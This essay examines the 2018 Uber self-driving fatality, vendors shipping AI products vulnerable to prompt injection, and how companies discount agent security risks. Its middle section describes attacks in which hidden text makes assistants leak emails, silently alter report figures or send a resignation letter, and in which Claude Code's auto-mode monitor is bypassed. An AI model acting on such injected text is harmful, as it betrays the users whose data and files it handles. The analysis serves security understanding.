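Uber's earlier trips were weak evidence that the risk of a death was low. Its cars had driven the 11.2-mile route about 50,000 times. Under the 3/n rule used for the shuttle, that record could not rule out a risk of one death in about 17,000 trips, or 190,000 miles, whereas US drivers average roughly one death in 90 million miles. Trips with two operators were also weak evidence of how safe the cars would be with one.

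### The email of March 13

Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, an operations manager in Uber's self-driving unit, sent an 890-word email to seven executives and lawyers, including the unit's head, Eric Meyhofer, and its vice president of software. The Information published it that December. Miller wrote that the cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage", usually because of the operator's behavior or the technology. He said a car had been damaged "nearly every other day in February" and wrote, "We shouldn't be hitting things every 15,000 miles." He also wrote that operators were rarely fired for repeated infractions and that several did not seem to have been properly vetted or trained.

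Miller described a car that had driven along a sidewalk, and a near miss in which only a swerve by the driver in the next lane prevented a crash. Logs of such incidents went unreviewed for days or weeks, according to the BBC's *Uber told self-drive cars unsafe days before accident*. Miller recommended cutting the fleet by up to 85 percent and stopping tests after every accident. He also wanted a second person back in each car, as Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018) recounts.

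Damage every other day would mean about 14 incidents in February alone, but the records Uber gave the NTSB average about two a month. The NTSB's figure covers only cars in autonomous mode, so Miller probably counted more kinds of damage. In 33 of the 37 cases in Uber's records, another vehicle had hit Uber's, so an executive who looked only at those records could have concluded that other drivers were the problem.

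How often operators had to take over was a better measure of the danger. Miller put it at once every one to three miles, according to Smart Cities Dive. The New York Times, whose reporter spoke to Cheddar, found from internal documents that Uber's cars averaged 13 miles between interventions, against nearly 5,600 for Waymo, the self-driving company that began at Google. The comparison is loose because companies test on different roads and may count interventions differently. Even at 13 miles, an operator would have had to step in almost once per lap of the Tempe route.

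According to Gizmodo, the executives did not reply, but Miller's superior told him the team would look into it. Miller's account deserves some caution because he was about to leave for another job and later worked for a startup run by an engineer Uber had fired. However, he wrote it before the crash, and The Information confirmed its claims with 20 current and former employees. Uber could not have retrained its operators in five days, but it could have parked the cars, as it did at all its sites the day after Herzberg died.

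### Pressure to show progress

Uber's self-driving unit was preparing to give the company's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, a demonstration ride around April 2018. Seven current and former employees told Business Insider that senior leaders were preoccupied with making the ride pleasant despite many warnings about safety. According to employees and documents, the unit turned off emergency braking partly for this reason. Meyhofer also wanted to show Khosrowshahi impressive numbers, such as miles driven. The 4brad blog commentary *Uber's quest for a "smoother ride" brought them down* argues that the project's survival depended on the ride, since Khosrowshahi might have closed or sold the unit if he was unimpressed.

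These accounts are mostly anonymous and date from after the crash. The technical reasons given to the NTSB could alone explain the braking decisions. The two explanations are also hard to separate, because a car that brakes for imaginary obstacles is both dangerous and unpleasant to ride in. Production pressure is clearer in the staffing decision, because Uber itself said that using one operator per car allowed it to test more cars.

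### Who paid

Herzberg, who was homeless and had no say in the testing, suffered the greatest harm. Uber settled with her husband and daughter within two weeks for an undisclosed sum. In March 2019 Sheila Polk, an Arizona county attorney, found no basis for criminal charges against the company. Prosecutors charged the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to a lesser offense, endangerment, in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. In December 2020 Uber sold its self-driving unit to Aurora, another self-driving company, for shares and invested $400 million in Aurora as part of the deal.

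The division of criminal responsibility roughly follows the NTSB's finding that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road because her phone distracted her. It also found that Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and a failure to guard against complacency, all of which it traced to an "inadequate safety culture". Uber's self-driving unit had no safety division or formal safety plan, and its head of operations, who had no background in safety management, also served as safety manager. The NTSB listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk, while impaired by methamphetamine, as a further factor.

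Bruce Landsberg, the board's vice chairman, wrote that "the sequence of events was predictable except for the exact time and place". The training with dummies, the phone violations and Miller's email all came before the crash, so his judgment does not rest on hindsight alone, although people are prone to hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an event as more foreseeable once they know it has happened.

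### Arizona's oversight and Uber's changes

The NTSB named Arizona's weak oversight as another contributing factor. California required a permit for testing, and in December 2016 it revoked the registrations of Uber's test cars because the company refused to apply for one. Uber moved the cars to Arizona, where the governor welcomed them. Arizona did not require an application or safety plan from companies that kept a person in the car. The governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after the death, but by November 2019 the state had not changed its rules, so other companies could still test there as Uber had.

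Uber returned to public roads in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. Each car carried two people, and a camera sounded a chime and alerted a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds. Volvo's braking system stayed on, because Uber had changed its radar frequency and agreed with Volvo on which system had priority. The software now allowed for jaywalkers, kept an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object, and braked hard even when that would only make a crash less severe. In Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash, a September 2018 version began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

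Engineers had made these changes in about nine months, so they were feasible. However, their success at 25 mph does not show that the braking would have worked as smoothly at 45 mph. Uber also set up an independent safety department and let any employee request a halt to testing. It expected a full safety management system to take until 2024, but sold its self-driving unit before completing the system.

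### Driverless cars in late 2026

By January 2019, California had issued 62 permits for testing self-driving cars with an operator and one for testing without, and it had approved no company for regular public service. Waymo now carries passengers in more than a dozen US metropolitan areas with nobody at the wheel. Aguilar Prieto (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* that the company used freeways in five of those areas until November 2026.

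On November 5, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101 south of San Francisco (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). In a separate incident, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. On November 11, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the company from freeways. The DMV cited "recurring incursions" into construction zones despite earlier corrective measures (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). Waymo said the construction-zone incidents had involved no collisions or injuries, then also paused freeway driving in its other markets. It had halted freeway rides in California once before, earlier that year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

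California banned Waymo from freeways in response to near misses, six days after the construction-zone incident. The state could do this because Waymo needed its permission to operate. The ban covers both the deployment and driverless-testing permits, and Waymo must satisfy officials before it can return to the freeways.

Whether the ban makes people safer is uncertain. Fortune reported in November that Waymo had analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles and calculated that its cars were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. If that held on freeways, moving passengers into human-driven cars could cause more injuries than it prevented. But an average over all those miles is weak evidence of how safe the cars are in construction zones, where a car at freeway speed could hit a road worker.

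### Which step failed

Uber failed mainly at prioritization. It had recognized most of the hazard, since its trainers prepared operators for jaywalkers, its supervisors had caught people using phones, and employees had objected to the lone operator. But the NTSB found that Uber did not adequately recognize the risk of complacency, so recognition also failed in part. Uber treated inattention as individual misconduct, although decades of research had shown it to be a normal effect of supervising automation. Miller's email was an attempt at mobilization, but it came late and went to executives who had no safety department to pass it to. Uber had the engineers, money and authority to act, as it showed within a day of the crash and over the following nine months, but before the crash it had used them to put more cars on the road.

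## Prompt injection: why vendors ship a flaw they acknowledge

Companies that sell AI products openly discuss prompt injection, an attack that plants instructions in text an AI system reads, whereas Robbie Miller's warning about Uber's test cars did not become public for nine months. OpenAI received a private report of prompt injection in May 2022, and by December 2025 it was telling customers that the problem would probably never go away completely. Over the same period, OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google gave their models access to inboxes, company files, web browsers and programmers' computers, where an attack can do much more damage.

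### Why a model cannot separate instructions from data

A large language model receives its whole input as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts what comes next. If a company builds an assistant that summarizes email, the company's instructions, the user's request and the text of each email all go into that sequence. A sentence in an email can therefore affect the model in the same way as a sentence from the user.

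In September 2022 Riley Goodside publicly demonstrated this flaw in GPT-3, an OpenAI model that developers were already building into their own software. He asked it to translate a sentence into French, but the sentence contained an instruction to ignore the request and write something silly instead. The model followed that instruction, even after he added a warning that the text might contain tricks. The next day, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, the software developer Simon Willison (2022) named the problem "prompt injection" after SQL injection, an older attack on databases.

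In SQL injection, someone types a database command into a form field meant for something else, such as a name. If the website pastes that text into its own command, the database runs the user's command too. Programmers prevent this by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately, so the database never treats the text as a command. In 2022, Willison hoped language models would get a similar fix. By April 2023 he thought it "extremely difficult, if not impossible" with existing models.

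In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains why prompt injection is hard to fix. A database handles commands and stored data differently, but a language model only predicts the next token. Developers can mark untrusted text, train the model to prioritize their own instructions, or scan for attacks. These measures help somewhat, but they try to add a distinction the model lacks. Lists of forbidden phrases help least, because an attacker can reword an instruction endlessly.

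In a study that Willison summarizes, Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found that models identify the source of text partly by its style, so text written like a model's own reasoning can be mistaken for that reasoning. When the researchers reworded such attacks to look less like the expected format, the average success rate fell from 61 percent to 10 percent, although the meaning would have seemed almost unchanged to a human reader. Models do distinguish sources to some extent, but an attacker can influence how they classify text.

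### The lethal trifecta

Making a translation app write nonsense is harmless. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, argues that an attacker can easily steal data when one system combines three capabilities:

- access to private data, such as email or company files
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image an attacker could have written
- a way to send information out

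A stranger can then email the assistant and tell it to forward the user's password resets. Loading an image or showing the user a link may also be enough to send data out. In January 2026 Willison described a demonstrated attack on Superhuman, an AI email product. When a user asked for a summary of recent mail, one hostile message made the assistant send the contents of dozens of other emails, some of them financial, legal or medical, to an attacker's online form. Superhuman treated the report as urgent and fixed the flaw.

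Removing any one of the capabilities prevents this kind of theft. An email assistant cannot do its job without private data or messages from strangers, so the practical choice is usually to restrict what it can send. OpenAI did this in June 2026 with Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting that limits outgoing network requests. Ordinary software enforces the limits, so text that manipulates the model cannot remove them. Willison praised the design but pointed out that it implies ChatGPT's default settings do not protect robustly against such theft. OpenAI's head of security, Dane Stuckey, said the mode was "not meant for everyone" because it makes ChatGPT less useful.

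The trifecta describes data theft, but an attacker can also get an assistant that edits documents or runs commands to corrupt a report or delete files without sending any data out. Lockdown Mode would not necessarily prevent this.

### Warnings and product launches, 2022 to 2025

Preamble, a company that had found the flaw while testing GPT-3, gave the first private warning. It emailed OpenAI on May 3, 2022, and OpenAI confirmed receipt within 30 minutes, according to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022). *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks* (Selvi, 2022) credits Jon Cefalu with that report. Preamble published its account only on September 22, after Goodside's examples had made the problem public.

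Little was at stake then. On September 15, three days after Willison named the attack, a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer anyone who mentioned remote work. Strangers soon got it to threaten to overthrow the president. This embarrassed the startup, but the bot had no private data to leak and could only post tweets.

Prompt injection became more dangerous as companies connected models to more tools. By June 2025 Willison had listed more than a dozen products in which researchers had demonstrated data theft, starting with ChatGPT in April 2023 and including products from Google, Amazon, Slack and Anthropic. The latest was Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. Rehberger reported more Copilot flaws to Microsoft that year. *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, on his blog Embrace The Red, lists them as patched.

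Willison writes that vendors promptly fixed almost all the flaws on his list, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave. They responded much better than Uber did to Miller's email. However, each fix blocked only one route in one product, and vendors kept launching products with the same underlying weakness.

In October 2025 OpenAI launched Atlas, a web browser in which ChatGPT can click and type on the user's behalf. Several security researchers then showed that a few words hidden in a Google document or a clipboard link could change the agent's behavior (Fortune, 2025). Brave, a rival browser company that had already disclosed a flaw in Perplexity's AI browser, Comet, warned that all AI-powered browsers were vulnerable to such attacks.

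On December 8, the NCSC advised developers to assume that an attacker may gain control of the model, and to limit the damage with ordinary software rather than rely on keeping hostile text out. While a model reads something from an outsider, it should have no more power than the developer would give that outsider, so an assistant that reads strangers' emails should have no access to sensitive tools. If an organization cannot tolerate the remaining risk, David C writes, the task "may not be a good use case" for a language model.

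Two weeks later OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) compared prompt injection to online scams and called it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". OpenAI had trained an AI attacker to look for weaknesses in Atlas. In one attack it found, the user asked the agent for an out-of-office reply, but a hostile email in the user's inbox made the agent send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive instead. OpenAI retrained the agent against such attacks and gave every Atlas user the new version.

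It left some of the remaining risk to users. It advised them to browse without logging in to their accounts when possible, check carefully before confirming a purchase or an email, and avoid broad requests such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed", even though a busy person might want an agent for that kind of task.

OpenAI and the NCSC agree that the flaw can't be eliminated for now, and both recommend several layers of defense. But OpenAI's post is mostly about making attacks rarer and harder to carry out, while the NCSC focuses mainly on what happens when one succeeds. This difference matters most for agents with a lot of authority, because even a rare successful attack on one could cause serious harm.

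### The Copilot for Word attack

On March 6, 2026, Håkon Måløy, a Norwegian data scientist, reported to Microsoft that Copilot would follow instructions hidden in a Word document where a human reader could not see them. iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm* describes his demonstration. When someone used such a document as source material for a report, Copilot halved the financial figures and copied the hidden instructions into the report, which could then infect any document drafted from it. Copilot mentioned neither change to the user, according to TechRadar's *Expert warns this dangerous Microsoft Word worm can burrow into Copilot*.

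Microsoft confirmed the behavior on March 31. In early April it released a new version of Copilot's editing feature, which stopped Måløy's original wording, but a reworded attack worked. On July 14 Microsoft upgraded the underlying model to GPT-5.5. By July 15 Måløy had broken that defense too, this time on the newer GPT-5.6. He published his findings on July 28, after 144 days instead of the customary 90, and withheld the exact wording because Microsoft still had no complete fix. jmason.ie's *AI Worming through Word* (2026) quotes him as crediting Microsoft with making the attack harder each time, but saying that its fixes blocked only "the specific payloads reported".

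Måløy doubts that a better detector would solve the problem. A model has to read hostile text to judge it, and by then the text may already have influenced the judgment. A second model that checks the first has the same weakness. This is a good argument against relying on language models as guards, but it does not apply to restrictions enforced by ordinary software. Microsoft could, for example, prevent Copilot from drafting with files from outside the customer's organization, but customers would lose a feature that many presumably want.

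Microsoft has sold more than 30 million Copilot seats. In The Next Web's *A hidden line in a Word doc can rewrite your numbers*, the company says that it blocks malicious instructions at several points, and that customers should be careful with unknown content and review what Copilot produces. An employee who compares every figure in a draft with its source would probably catch the attack, but would lose much of the time Copilot was supposed to save.

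Måløy reported two other Copilot flaws in 2026. One let a malicious web page plant a false memory that persisted across a user's sessions, and Microsoft fixed it automatically for every customer. The other let hidden instructions in outside emails change meeting times in a daily summary or insert internal material into replies. Microsoft's fix for that one works only if the customer has turned on a setting that labels external senders. The Word attack is probably the hardest of the three to fix because it exploits the product's intended function, writing new documents from old ones.

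### Rehberger's argument and Willison's forecast

Rehberger sees the launches as a case of Vaughan's normalization of deviance, the process by which NASA came to accept damaged O-rings. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025) quotes him arguing that vendors treat model output as reliable although they know it is not, especially when an attacker is involved. Most of the time nothing goes wrong, so vendors and their customers relax their precautions and drop human oversight, confusing "the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security".

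Acknowledging a hazard does not prevent drift. NASA formally recorded that the booster joint had no reliable backup, then flew for almost three more years. OpenAI and Microsoft both say publicly that their defenses are incomplete, but this does not show that vendors have avoided the confusion Rehberger describes. Better evidence against Rehberger would be products that become more restricted as warnings accumulate. Lockdown Mode is one example, but most launches since 2022 have made products less restricted.

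The clearest evidence of drift comes from users. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports on Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software on a programmer's computer. By default it used to ask permission before many kinds of action, and users approved 97 percent of these requests. By June 2026 about half of the active users of its command-line version had written standing rules to let some commands run without asking, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off altogether.

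In January 2026, Willison (2026) forecast a "Challenger disaster" for the security of coding agents within a year in *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends*. He said that he and many others let these agents do almost anything on their computers, and that each time nothing bad happens he thinks, "oh, it's fine". He also admitted that he had predicted a headline-grabbing prompt injection attack every six months and had been wrong every time. Those misses are a reason to discount his forecast somewhat, but they are weaker evidence about the danger itself, because agents now have far more users and far more access than when he started predicting.

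A compromise of Cline, another coding agent, came fairly close to what he had in mind. Cline's developers used Claude Code to sort incoming bug reports, which anyone could submit. The researcher Adnan Khan found that text in a report's title could hijack the sorting agent and, after several further steps, expose the credentials for publishing new versions of Cline. Khan reported the flaw privately, but Cline's developers did not deal with it promptly, and an unknown attacker used it to publish an altered version. That version only installed an unrelated AI assistant, OpenClaw, on users' machines, but it could have stolen passwords or deleted files.

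Microsoft has observed many real attempts to plant lasting recommendations in the memory of AI assistants. Hackers also took over high-profile Instagram accounts by asking Meta's AI support bot to link the accounts to new email addresses. Willison thought this hardly qualified as prompt injection, because the bot was authorized to make the change and the hackers didn't need to trick it.

On May 20, 2026, Willison wrote that "we still haven't seen" the disaster, and in August he said he hoped to be wrong by the end of the year. His posts on prompt injection up to September 17 describe no attack on coding agents with losses on that scale. Those posts don't cover the autumn, so they don't show whether the forecast had come true by December.

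### Anthropic's tests of auto mode

Anthropic replies to critics that its agents now resist attacks well and that the human supervision they replace was poor. Auto mode, introduced in March 2026, drops most permission requests. A classifier, a separate AI model, reviews each action and blocks those that look destructive or go beyond what the user asked for. On August 14, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans.

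To compare auto mode with human review, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. They knew that someone was evaluating them but not what for. Partway through each session, the research company replaced one ordinary permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. Auto mode would have blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. The testers also grew complacent, as Uber's operators had, refusing about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

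The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than programmers protecting their own files. But Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Users chose which mode to work in, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Even so, there is a fairly strong case that auto mode is safer than the average person clicking "approve". Willison accepts this but points out that auto mode still let through 11 percent of the dangerous commands.

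That comparison covers dangerous commands in general. For prompt injection, Anthropic commissioned tests from an outside company, Trajectory Labs. Trajectory Labs wrote 72 attack scenarios, kept them secret from Anthropic, and ran each one ten times. An attack counted as successful if it would have caused irreversible harm, such as leaking data or sending money. The tests also covered Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

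| Agent and model | Protection | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 | Auto mode | 0 of 720 |
| Claude Code with Anthropic's latest models | Permission checks off | 0.09% on average |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | Auto-review, a similar automatic check | 5.83% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | Full access | 19.03% |

The Claude models resisted almost every attack even with permission checks off, so this test gives little information about how much protection auto mode adds. OpenAI had released a new version of auto-review by the time Anthropic published, so the comparison with Codex may already have been out of date.

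An independent public experiment had a similar result. Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email a test assistant running on the older Claude Opus 4.6 and try to make it reveal a secret. He had instructed it never to disclose credentials in response to anything in an email. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and none succeeded. In 2022, a single sentence was enough to redirect GPT-3, so the models have clearly improved a lot.

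### What 0 of 720 can show

The 3/n rule from the *Challenger* calculation gives an upper bound on the success rate of these attacks. For 720 attempts without a success it is 3/720, or about 0.4 percent. If the true rate were 0.4 percent, a test of this size would still produce no successes about 6 percent of the time:

(1 − 0.004)^720 ≈ 0.056

A rate of 0.4 percent sounds small, but an attacker can try many times at almost no cost. The chance of at least one success in 1,000 independent attempts would be

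1 − (1 − 0.004)^1000 ≈ 0.98

or about 98 percent. For Irarrázaval's 6,000 attempts the upper bound is 0.05 percent, which would give an attacker about a 39 percent chance over 1,000 attempts.

The true rates could be far lower. At 0.001 percent, an attacker making 1,000 attempts would have only about a 1 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The test cannot distinguish a rate this low from one that would make mass attacks almost certain to succeed.

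The upper bound is also too low if the ten runs of each scenario tended to end the same way. If they always did, Trajectory Labs had only 72 independent observations, and the bound rises to 3/72, or about 4 percent. Real attacks are not independent either, because an attacker who finds wording that works can send it to thousands of people who use the same model, and wording that fails once may fail everywhere.

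The most serious limitation is that the bound applies only to attacks like the ones in the test, and a larger test would not remove it. Trajectory Labs had tuned its attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. A determined attacker would study the current model and auto mode, and change methods after each failure.

### An attack that got through

Rehberger did so within two weeks of auto mode becoming the default. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* recounts that his attack began when a user asked Claude Code, running Opus 5 in auto mode, to summarize a web page. The page led the agent through a series of steps that each looked harmless. The agent followed its safety training by declining to run a program from the site, and wrote its own instead. Rehberger had anticipated this, and the agent's program ran his hidden code. He tested three variants of the attack five times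 each, with success rates between 60 and 80 percent.

Each variant was run only five times, so 80 percent means four successes and the true rate is very uncertain. Four out of five is still plainly too high to fit a bound of 0.4 percent, or even 4 percent. In a few runs the agent noticed the malicious program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the command, apparently because it rated the cleanup as more dangerous than the attack.

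A commenter on the discussion site Lobsters objected that this was not a classic prompt injection, because the agent never followed malicious instructions from the web page. Willison (2026) agreed in an update to *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* and called it a "confused environment attack", in which the attacker arranges the agent's surroundings so that its own reasonable choices cause the harm. If that is right, the attack does not contradict the Trajectory Labs result, which concerned injected instructions. But the distinction matters little to a programmer whose computer has run a stranger's code, and auto mode is supposed to stop harmful actions whatever their cause. AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* reports another attack that does use injected text and works against both auto mode and Codex's auto-review.

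Anthropic told Rehberger that auto mode was working as designed and was, in his paraphrase, "a convenience feature backed by a best-effort classifier, not a security guarantee". Its announcement had conceded that auto mode "does not eliminate risk" and advised users to review high-stakes changes themselves. Anthropic staff had sounded more confident. Cat Wu told Willison before the launch that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack", and Thariq Shihipar wrote afterwards that they should have titled the announcement "defeating the lethal trifecta". Customers who heard those remarks might reasonably have expected stronger protection than a best-effort classifier provides.

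### Who decides and who pays

Rehberger and Willison recommend running coding agents in a sandbox that holds no passwords and restricts internet access, which limits the damage even if the model is completely fooled. Willison thinks the technology already exists and mainly needs to become easier to use, so a much safer default seems feasible for coding agents. A sandbox would help less with an office assistant, whose job is to read strangers' messages and act on private files. To act on the warnings, vendors of such assistants would have to sell a product that does less.

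Vendors have strong reasons to ship products they know are vulnerable to prompt injection. Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted auto mode complete about 25 percent more code changes, although keen adopters may have been more productive anyway. According to The Next Web, Microsoft's revenue from Copilot rose 60 percent in one quarter. The vendor collects this income, while most of the loss from a successful attack falls on the customer, or on people who never chose to use an AI assistant but whose medical or financial details were in the customer's inbox. Economists call this an externality, a cost that falls on people outside the organization making the decision.

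Incentives and deliberate calculation explain the vendors' behavior better than blocked information does, because the vendors publish the warnings themselves. Their calculation may be sound. The benefits are large and immediate, no complete fix is available, and publicly known losses from prompt injection have been modest compared with the number of users. A vendor that withdrew its agents would probably lose its customers to a competitor whose agents had the same flaw.

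Leaving partial fixes switched off is harder to defend. Stuckey argues for keeping Lockdown Mode optional because most people face little risk and would lose useful features. But someone with sensitive files may not know that the setting exists, or that an assistant needs it. Microsoft's Outlook fix likewise works only if each customer's administrators turn on a setting. In both cases the vendor knows more about the danger than the person who has to choose.

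The history of SQL injection suggests that safer defaults may come late. Programmers first described the attack in the 1990s, and according to David C it peaked around 2010, when databases had become a core part of many websites but few of those sites were protected. Better defaults came only after a decade of breaches, even though SQL injection, unlike prompt injection, had a complete technical fix. On October 22, eight weeks after Willison wrote about Rehberger's attack, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most of its Claude apps on the same plans.

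## Companies that deploy AI agents: how rare losses are discounted

A company that buys an AI agent decides which files, accounts and systems the agent can reach. The vendor's defenses affect how often an attack succeeds, but the permissions the customer grants largely determine how much damage a successful attack can do. Most customers know that agents are risky, yet many have given them wide access before setting up ordinary controls. In October 2026 hackers stole $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, partly through one of its own AI tools.

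### What companies know about their agents

Most of the figures on this come from companies that sell security products. *AI agents: The new attack surface* (2025) reports a survey of 353 IT professionals with security responsibilities, conducted by Dimensional Research for SailPoint, which sells access-management software. Eighty-two percent said their organizations used agents, and 96 percent considered agents a growing security threat, but only 44 percent said their organizations had policies for securing them. Twenty-three percent said someone had tricked their agents into revealing credentials. Even so, 98 percent planned to use more agents within a year.

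For *The 2026 State of AI in Enterprise Infrastructure Security*, Teleport, which sells access controls for computer infrastructure, surveyed 205 security and infrastructure leaders. Seventy percent said their AI systems had more access than a person doing the same job would get. Among companies that gave AI systems too much access, 76 percent had suffered an incident, compared with 17 percent of those that kept access to a minimum. Companies that give AI broad access may also use it more, which would explain part of the gap. Teleport also has a commercial interest in the finding.

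IBM, another seller of security software, publishes a yearly study of organizations that have suffered a data breach. The 2025 edition of its *Cost of a Data Breach Report* covers 600 organizations studied by the Ponemon Institute. Thirteen percent reported a breach of their AI models or applications, and 97 percent of that group had lacked proper access controls for AI. But that group contains only about 78 organizations, and IBM gives no matching figure for organizations that avoided such a breach. If nine in ten of those also lacked controls, the controls might make little difference.

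Companies do seem to be catching up. The World Economic Forum and the consulting firm Accenture, which sells security services, surveyed 804 executives and specialists in 92 countries for *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026*. Sixty-four percent said their organizations had a process for checking the security of AI tools before deploying them, up from 37 percent a year earlier. The respondents were not the same people in both years, but the increase is large.

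Government surveys use better samples but cover AI less. The UK government's *Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2025* asked a random sample of 2,180 businesses about security in general. Fewer than a quarter had a formal incident response plan, although about three quarters of large businesses did. Only 27 percent had a board member responsible for cyber security, down from 38 percent in 2021. A government survey of 350 businesses, published in 2024, found that nearly half of those using AI had no security practices specific to it.

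These surveys suggest that failure to recognize the risks is not the main reason companies don't act. Some of the delay is understandable, since agents were new in 2025 and policies take time to write. But most companies deployed agents before the policies were ready, when they could have waited.

### The Gordon-Loeb model

In *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002), Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb of the University of Maryland worked out how much a company should spend on security if it cares only about its own costs. Suppose a company would lose L dollars in a breach, and that the chance of a breach this year is v if it spends nothing. Spending z dollars lowers that chance to S(z). The company picks z to make its total expected cost as small as possible:

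total cost = z + S(z) × L

One formula Gordon and Loeb use for the breach probability is S(z) = v/(az + 1), where a measures how effective each dollar is. Early dollars reduce the risk a lot and later ones less. The company should keep spending until one more dollar reduces its expected loss by exactly one dollar. Setting the derivative of the total cost to zero gives

avL/(az + 1)² = 1, so z = (√(avL) − 1)/a

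If avL is 1 or less, even the first dollar saves no more than it costs, and the best choice is to spend nothing.

If a company has a 10 percent chance (v) of a $10 million breach (L), and a is 0.00001 per dollar, the first $100,000 of spending halves the risk. If the company bears the whole loss, avL is 10 and it should spend about $216,000. If customers or strangers bear part of the loss, the company counts only its own share as L.

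| Share of the loss the company bears | Its best spending | Remaining chance of a breach | Expected cost to everyone, including spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $216,000 | 3.2% | $532,000 |
| 40% | $100,000 | 5% | $600,000 |
| 10% | $0 | 10% | $1,000,000 |

The company that bears 10 percent of the loss saves $216,000 on security but on average leaves everyone combined about $468,000 worse off. Its managers can make this choice without being biased or badly informed.

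The same formula also applies when a company bears the whole loss but misjudges the risk. If its managers think the chance of a breach is 1 percent when it is really 10 percent, avL again comes to 1 and they again spend nothing. Better information would help this company, while one that expects others to pay would need to bear a larger share of the loss.

Gordon and Loeb's best-known result is that, for both families of formulas they studied, the best spending never exceeds 1/e, or about 37 percent, of the expected loss. The limit is 37 percent when each extra dollar cuts the remaining risk by a constant percentage, and 25 percent with the formula used here. So even a company that pays for all the harm it causes should accept some risk, and a breach does not prove that it spent too little. In 2015 Gordon, Loeb and two colleagues extended the result to externalities, finding that harm to outsiders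 justifies extra spending of at most 37 percent of the outsiders' expected loss.

The 37 percent ceiling depends on the formula. In 2006, Kjell Hausken and Jan Willemson each published other plausible formulas under which the best spending can exceed it. This could easily happen if a control does almost nothing until it is nearly complete, as with a sandbox that gives almost no protection while one network connection is open.

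Other assumptions matter more for AI agents. The model has a single possible loss of known size, and it uses only the average loss, which leaves out the danger of bankruptcy. That danger is a reason for the company to spend more, but its owners may prefer to spend less because they can lose no more than the company is worth. If a company worth $50 million causes $500 million of damage, its owners bear only 10 percent of the loss. The model also leaves out how attackers react to a company's defenses.

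Nobody has good estimates of v or a for agents. The cost z is uncertain too, because much of it is lost convenience.

### What a breach costs the company

Investors punish companies for breaches, but usually mildly. *Risk management, firm reputation, and the impact of successful cyberattacks on target firms* (Shinichi Kamiya and colleagues, 2021) found that share prices fell by roughly 1 percent on average around the announcement when attackers had taken customers' financial information, but found no clear fall after other attacks. One percent of a $10 billion company is $100 million, so a large listed company has some reason to try to prevent breaches.

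The direct cost of a cyber incident is typically small. Sasha Romanosky (2016), in *Examining the costs and causes of cyber incidents*, estimated that a typical incident cost the affected company less than $200,000, or about 0.4 percent of its yearly revenue. IBM's averages for 2025 are far higher, at $4.4 million worldwide and $10.2 million in the United States, partly because the samples differ and partly because a few enormous losses raise the averages. A manager who judges by what usually happens to similar companies will underestimate the expected loss, because most of it comes from the rare cases.

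Neither kind of figure includes all the harm to people whose data leaked. They may spend months dealing with fraud, and often cannot prove which company's breach caused it.

### Who is liable under the contract

A customer can rarely recover much of its loss from the vendor. The standard business terms of OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025 generally capped each company's liability at what the customer had paid over the previous 12 months. Under such a cap, a customer paying $200,000 a year could recover at most 2 percent of a $10 million loss. TermScout, a contract analysis company, reported in 2025 that 88 percent of the AI vendors it examined capped their own liability, while only 38 percent capped the customer's.

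The airline Delta faced a cap of this kind after a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers in July 2024. Delta estimated its losses at about $500 million, but CrowdStrike's lawyers said the contract limited the company's liability to less than $10 million. Delta sued, and in May 2025 a judge in Georgia let its claim of gross negligence go forward, so a cap may not protect a vendor that was extremely careless.

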